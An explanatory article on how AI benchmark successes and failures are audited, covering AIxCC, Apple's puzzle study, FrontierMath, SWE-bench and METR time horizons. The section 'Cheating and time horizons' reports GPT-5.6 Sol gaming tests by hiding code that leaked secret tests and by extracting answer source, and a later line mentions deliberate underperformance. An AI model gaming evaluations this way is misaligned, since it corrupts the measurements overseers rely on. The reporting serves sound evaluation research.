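*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the 2024 semifinal, the shares were 37% and 25%. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which made the shares in the final 77% and 61%, and later corrected the total to 63. The article also calls the 68% a share of the flaws the teams identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 found. A flaw counted if any of the seven systems found it, so a company using only one system should expect a lower share.

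DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per competition task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that this is the cost of each success, which could be proof of a flaw, a repair, a correct verdict on a report, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,400 successes. DARPA counted only 72 different flaws, planted and unplanted, so the same flaw must have counted many times. The total spending comes to about $5,000 for each different flaw.

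The organisers had not planted 18 of those 72 flaws, and the teams supplied repairs for 11 of the 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unplanted flaws, of which the teams had repaired 12. Nobody knows how many such flaws the programs contained, so the share that the systems found cannot be calculated. But these discoveries show that the systems were not limited to the kinds of flaw that the organisers thought to plant. DARPA then offered another $1.4 million for work on important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 flaws by the time this prize ended in March 2026.

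### What the failures in the contest meant

Zhang and colleagues checked how hard the planted flaws were to find by running a fuzzer, a standard tool that feeds a program huge numbers of inputs until it fails. Under good conditions, the fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. The contestants found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Those 22 are a better measure of what the AI systems added than the 86%, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of them to language models.

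Many of the contestants' failures had little to do with finding flaws. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the final, and a bug in another team's software blocked many of its repairs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three. They also gave each planted flaw to two simple AI agents under laboratory conditions, and the agents repaired nine that no finalist had. A zero in the contest was therefore often poor evidence of a limit on a system's capability.

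A repair can be hard to judge even when the location of the flaw is known. Human reviewers checked the simple agents' repairs that had passed all the automatic tests and found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some of the wrong repairs stopped the crash but left its cause in place, and others changed what the program was supposed to do. A contest that relied only on automatic tests would have counted them as successes.

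### Paying people to write hard tasks

Few researchers have time to write such tasks, and several funders have paid for the work. In late 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, asked for new benchmarks for AI agents. The tasks were to come from real professions, with the hardest taking an expert at least a few hours, and each benchmark was to include results from at least one agent. Open Philanthropy had noticed that people who disagreed about AI drew opposite conclusions from the same easy benchmarks. It wanted new ones where a good result would make a sceptic take automation more seriously and a bad result would reassure someone who was worried.

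In its call, Open Philanthropy also asked for a continuous scale of difficulty, so that scores would not jump from almost nothing to almost everything. A benchmark might range from changing one feature of a small program to reorganising a large one, with many steps in between. Evaluators could also give partial credit, or start an agent halfway through a task to see if it could finish. Open Philanthropy would accept benchmarks with only ten or twenty tasks, even if they cost thousands of dollars to run and needed people to grade them.

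Open Philanthropy expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project and had granted $25 million when its call for proposals closed in July 2024. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for tests of the kinds of web-based work done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for tests of software engineering. The largest of these three grants, $1.7 million to the Center for Open Science, was for a benchmark of how well language models can evaluate, replicate and carry out research. The grant announcements describe what the teams planned to build, so they are not evidence of how good the finished benchmarks were.

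METR bought individual tasks. In *Bounty*, an early version of its terms, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than 20. The tasks also had to be free of bugs and loopholes, so that a success or failure would reflect the agent's ability. In its later guide, METR offered $300 for each hour a professional would need. It told authors to keep their tasks off the public web and away from AI assistants that might train on them.

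METR paid out more than $100,000 before it stopped taking submissions in November 2024. Its guide doesn't give the number of tasks accepted, but at the standard rate, that total would buy about 330 hours of tasks, or 33 ten-hour tasks. Paying by length encourages people to write the long tasks that evaluators lack. It also gives them a reason to overestimate how long their tasks take, so METR would have to check their estimates before using them to measure a time horizon.

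The UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, paid for the author's time instead. In late 2024 AISI asked for tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. Applicants whose designs it approved received £2,000 for computing. If the finished task met its criteria, AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 for each hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 in total. Hourly pay gives authors no reason to exaggerate the task's length, though it could reward slow work. AISI extended the deadline because of unexpectedly high interest, but its page on the bounty lists no finished tasks.

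Unlike the other two programmes, AISI's bounty also covered harnesses for better elicitation. A new task can show that a model fails, but finding out why may take a better harness, as Claude Opus 4.6's two scores of zero on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate.

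## Retests and audits of failures and successes

An audit can change what a result means, just as a better harness can. When evaluators re-examined some prominent results from 2025 and 2026, they found puzzles with no solution, tests that rejected correct answers, budgets that ran out too soon, and successes that came from cheating or memorized answers.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that language models trained to reason at length fail completely once a puzzle gets big enough. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River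 Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

The models had to write out every move without using tools. The researchers took 25 samples at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero on large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models began to reason less, although they were well below the token limit. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models may face fundamental barriers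 to general reasoning.

### Replies about impossible puzzles and long answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across. Apple had tested larger groups with that boat and scored every attempt as a failure.

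In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argued that their main finding still held because most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that long answers did not fit within the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs. But models began to fail at seven or eight discs, where the list takes at most about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen had greatly overestimated the length of the answers in an earlier version of the reply, and accepts in the corrected version that the failures came well before the limit.

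His revised explanation is that models choose to stop early. In one rerun, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain an incomplete list of correct moves, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error usually came at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens and found that no model reached it, so a hard limit on length cannot explain the failures in that test either.

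Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. They did so with very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials for a firm conclusion. This suggests that the models knew the method. It is weaker evidence that they could work it out themselves, because the puzzle is famous and its solution is probably in their training data. It also doesn't show that they could carry out the method by hand, which is a separate skill. In Apple's own test, giving models the method helped them little, which fits with their already knowing it.

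A small, steady error rate would be enough to make a model's accuracy on Tower of Hanoi collapse as discs are added. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and cannot correct mistakes would solve 73% of puzzles with five discs, 8% with eight, and about one in 29,000 with ten. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so the model would solve far fewer puzzles even though it was just as good at choosing each move.

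Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation by turning off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's output. The model still collapsed, slightly sooner than before. But this removes only random variation, not the mistakes the model would make every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are better evidence against a steady error rate. It made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10. On River Crossing with three pairs, it went wrong after about four moves, far too soon for a 1% error rate to explain.

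### Which parts of Apple's claim survived

It still holds that these models failed on puzzles of modest size, well within their output limits, when they had to write out moves without tools. The early failures on River Crossing are also valid, because the puzzle with three pairs has a short solution. The results for six or more pairs were invalid, and those for more than 12 discs don't show whether the models lacked ability or output space.

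The claim about a fundamental barrier to reasoning held up less well. On Tower of Hanoi, the models may have known the method but made mistakes applying it. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the failures, as with addition in base 9. In Blocks World, the instructions needlessly asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, although the scorer accepted any valid one. Nobody has shown why the models reasoned less on larger puzzles. They may have been giving up, or they may have judged the full answer too long to be worth writing.

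*LEAD* (2026) uses a design that could settle part of the dispute. It gives models the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping and asks for both the move and the resulting position at each step. An evaluator can then distinguish a bad move from a mistake in keeping track of the pieces. In one version, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move. If it does this well but fails when it has to write the whole solution, the length of the task is the likely cause. The reasoning models Apple tested all came out in early 2025, so a rerun would also have to include newer ones for its results to apply to current systems.

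### Faulty tasks in FrontierMath

Lawsen found impossible puzzles by checking a known mathematical result, but faults in expert-level questions can be much harder to find. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Experts wrote and vetted the problems, and OpenAI funded the work.

In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A company blog post, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), says that the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly the same. Comparisons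 between models on the original version were therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two earlier faults in the hardest group of problems. In one, the grader was wrong, and regrading the saved answers gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch had to rerun the stronger models. Epoch also found an error in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, which was not the one its author had meant to ask.

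These faults also affected estimates of what models could ever do. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, all the available runs by models of GPT-5's generation had together solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch guessed that more runs would never bring the total to 70%. The later correction left 58% of the problems unchanged. The two percentages may be close by coincidence, because a model can sometimes solve a problem despite an error in it. Still, errors in the problems probably caused some of the failures that had looked like limits of the models.

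### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real software bugs from their descriptions and checks each fix with tests hidden from the model. Three experts reviewed each of its 500 tasks before its release in 2024. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%).

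Of the 82 faulty tasks, 49 had tests that required details a correct solution did not need. One test loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. Another 26 had tests that checked for features the description left out. In one of these, the description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three. The remaining seven had various other faults.

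If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later OpenAI audit also found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

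### Why errors gather among failed tasks

Faulty tasks tend to collect among the ones that models fail, as with the filtered questions in Humanity's Last Exam. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, and the faulty ones make up a growing share of what is left. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass because of a fault:

| Success rate on sound tasks | Share of failures caused by faulty tasks |
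|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 99% | 92% |

This makes it risky to choose an "expected to fail" task by looking for one that every strong model has failed. The better the models are, the more likely such a task is to be broken. It also means that OpenAI's 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors looked where faults were most likely. The 82 faulty tasks they found are 16.4% of the full set. They did not examine the other 362 tasks, which could have a different fault, such as a test that accepts a wrong solution.

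### How budget changes a failure

Even on a sound task, a failure can be misleading if the model reached a spending or time limit. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token limit on FrontierMath tenfold because models were increasingly reaching the old one.

A benchmark from September 2026 shows how much the budget can matter. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

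Epoch ran five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Every failed attempt ended because the budget ran out.

Epoch also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the harness. Across all its attempts, the model solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
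|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its two successes in the official run were not luck. Each success on the other three problems cost more than $300, and the official run would have stopped too early to record any of them. The model also failed some of its attempts at these three problems, so the larger budgets do not fully explain the difference. With only three or four attempts at each problem, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the larger budgets, the changed harness or the extra attempts.

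Finding the five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Someone who saw only the price of the successful attempts would think the model was far cheaper to use. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) raise a similar concern in *FrontierMath Erdős* about AI companies' announcements of solved problems, which usually leave out the failures and so give no success rate.

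The other 63 problems remained unsolved after 172 attempts, an average of fewer than three each. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, so they do not show that any particular problem is beyond the system's ability. The Lean format could also have hidden some mathematical ability. An AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language, but its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because the solution relied on a result missing from the Lean library.

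By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. An "expected to fail" label based on the September scores would therefore have needed a new forecast within two months.

### Cheating and time horizons

Some recorded successes also need auditing. METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, a measure it calls the time horizon. It could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by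 this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness.

The horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

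A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task six times, succeeding honestly once, failing honestly twice and cheating three times. Its success rate is 17% if the cheats count as failures, 33% if they are discarded, and 67% if they count as successes. None of these is clearly right, because a cheated attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

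Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have helped most to locate the boundary. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, far longer than any task in the suite. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

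The usual rule is sensible for someone who wants to know how much honest work to expect from a model, but it can underestimate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions may affect how often a model tries to cheat. The rule also works only for cheating that METR detects. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's private reasoning, which should make detection easier. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

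### Memorised answers

Even without cheating, a model can pass a test because it saw the answer in training. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had probably gained this setting in a version released around that time, and guessed that the hidden tests would check for it.

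OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but memory may not account for all 31 successes, since a model might sometimes guess an unstated requirement. An evaluator could test whether a model relied on memory by renaming the required function or setting, so that a remembered name would no longer pass.

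Another check is to compare a model's scores on tasks whose answers its developer has with its scores on tasks whose answers the developer lacks. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had every problem in FrontierMath's main set but only some of the solutions. In the hardest group, Epoch withheld both the problems and the solutions for 20 of the 48. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the main set, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In the hardest group, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch withheld. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't clearly show that access helped. The model also solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after it found a 2011 preprint with a shortcut. Epoch allowed web searches, so the success was legitimate, but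 it was better evidence that the model could find and use a paper than that it could do new mathematics.

Scores can be misleading in the other direction too, because a model may underperform on purpose.

### Checks for both kinds of task

These cases justify five checks, some of which an evaluator can make before running any model:

- Show that the task has a solution. A formula was enough for River Crossing. For open problems, evaluators can accept either a proof or a disproof, as Epoch does. Adamczewski and Bloom note that another benchmark, which asks for concrete objects such as graphs, estimates that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable. A project called First Proof avoids the issue by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published.
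- Run known-good solutions through the scorer. One is not enough if the tests came from the same solution. The original fix for each SWE-bench task passes that task's tests, including the unfair ones. A second fix by an engineer who has read only the description would expose a hidden requirement, and a deliberately wrong fix would show whether the tests are too lenient.
- Repeat the attempts. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same. One run used the web app and the other Epoch's harness, so more runs in each would be needed to separate the effect of the harness from chance.
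- Try several budgets. If the evaluator records what each success cost, one run with a limit of $1,000 also gives a rough idea of the result at $300. It is only rough because a model that can see its remaining budget, as it can in Epoch's harness, may work differently when it has less to spend.
- Read transcripts of both successes and failures. An audit that looks only for rejected correct answers can only raise a score, and one that looks only for cheating can only lower it. Tasks that the system was expected to pass need particular care, because nobody is surprised by a success there and a shortcut can easily go unnoticed.
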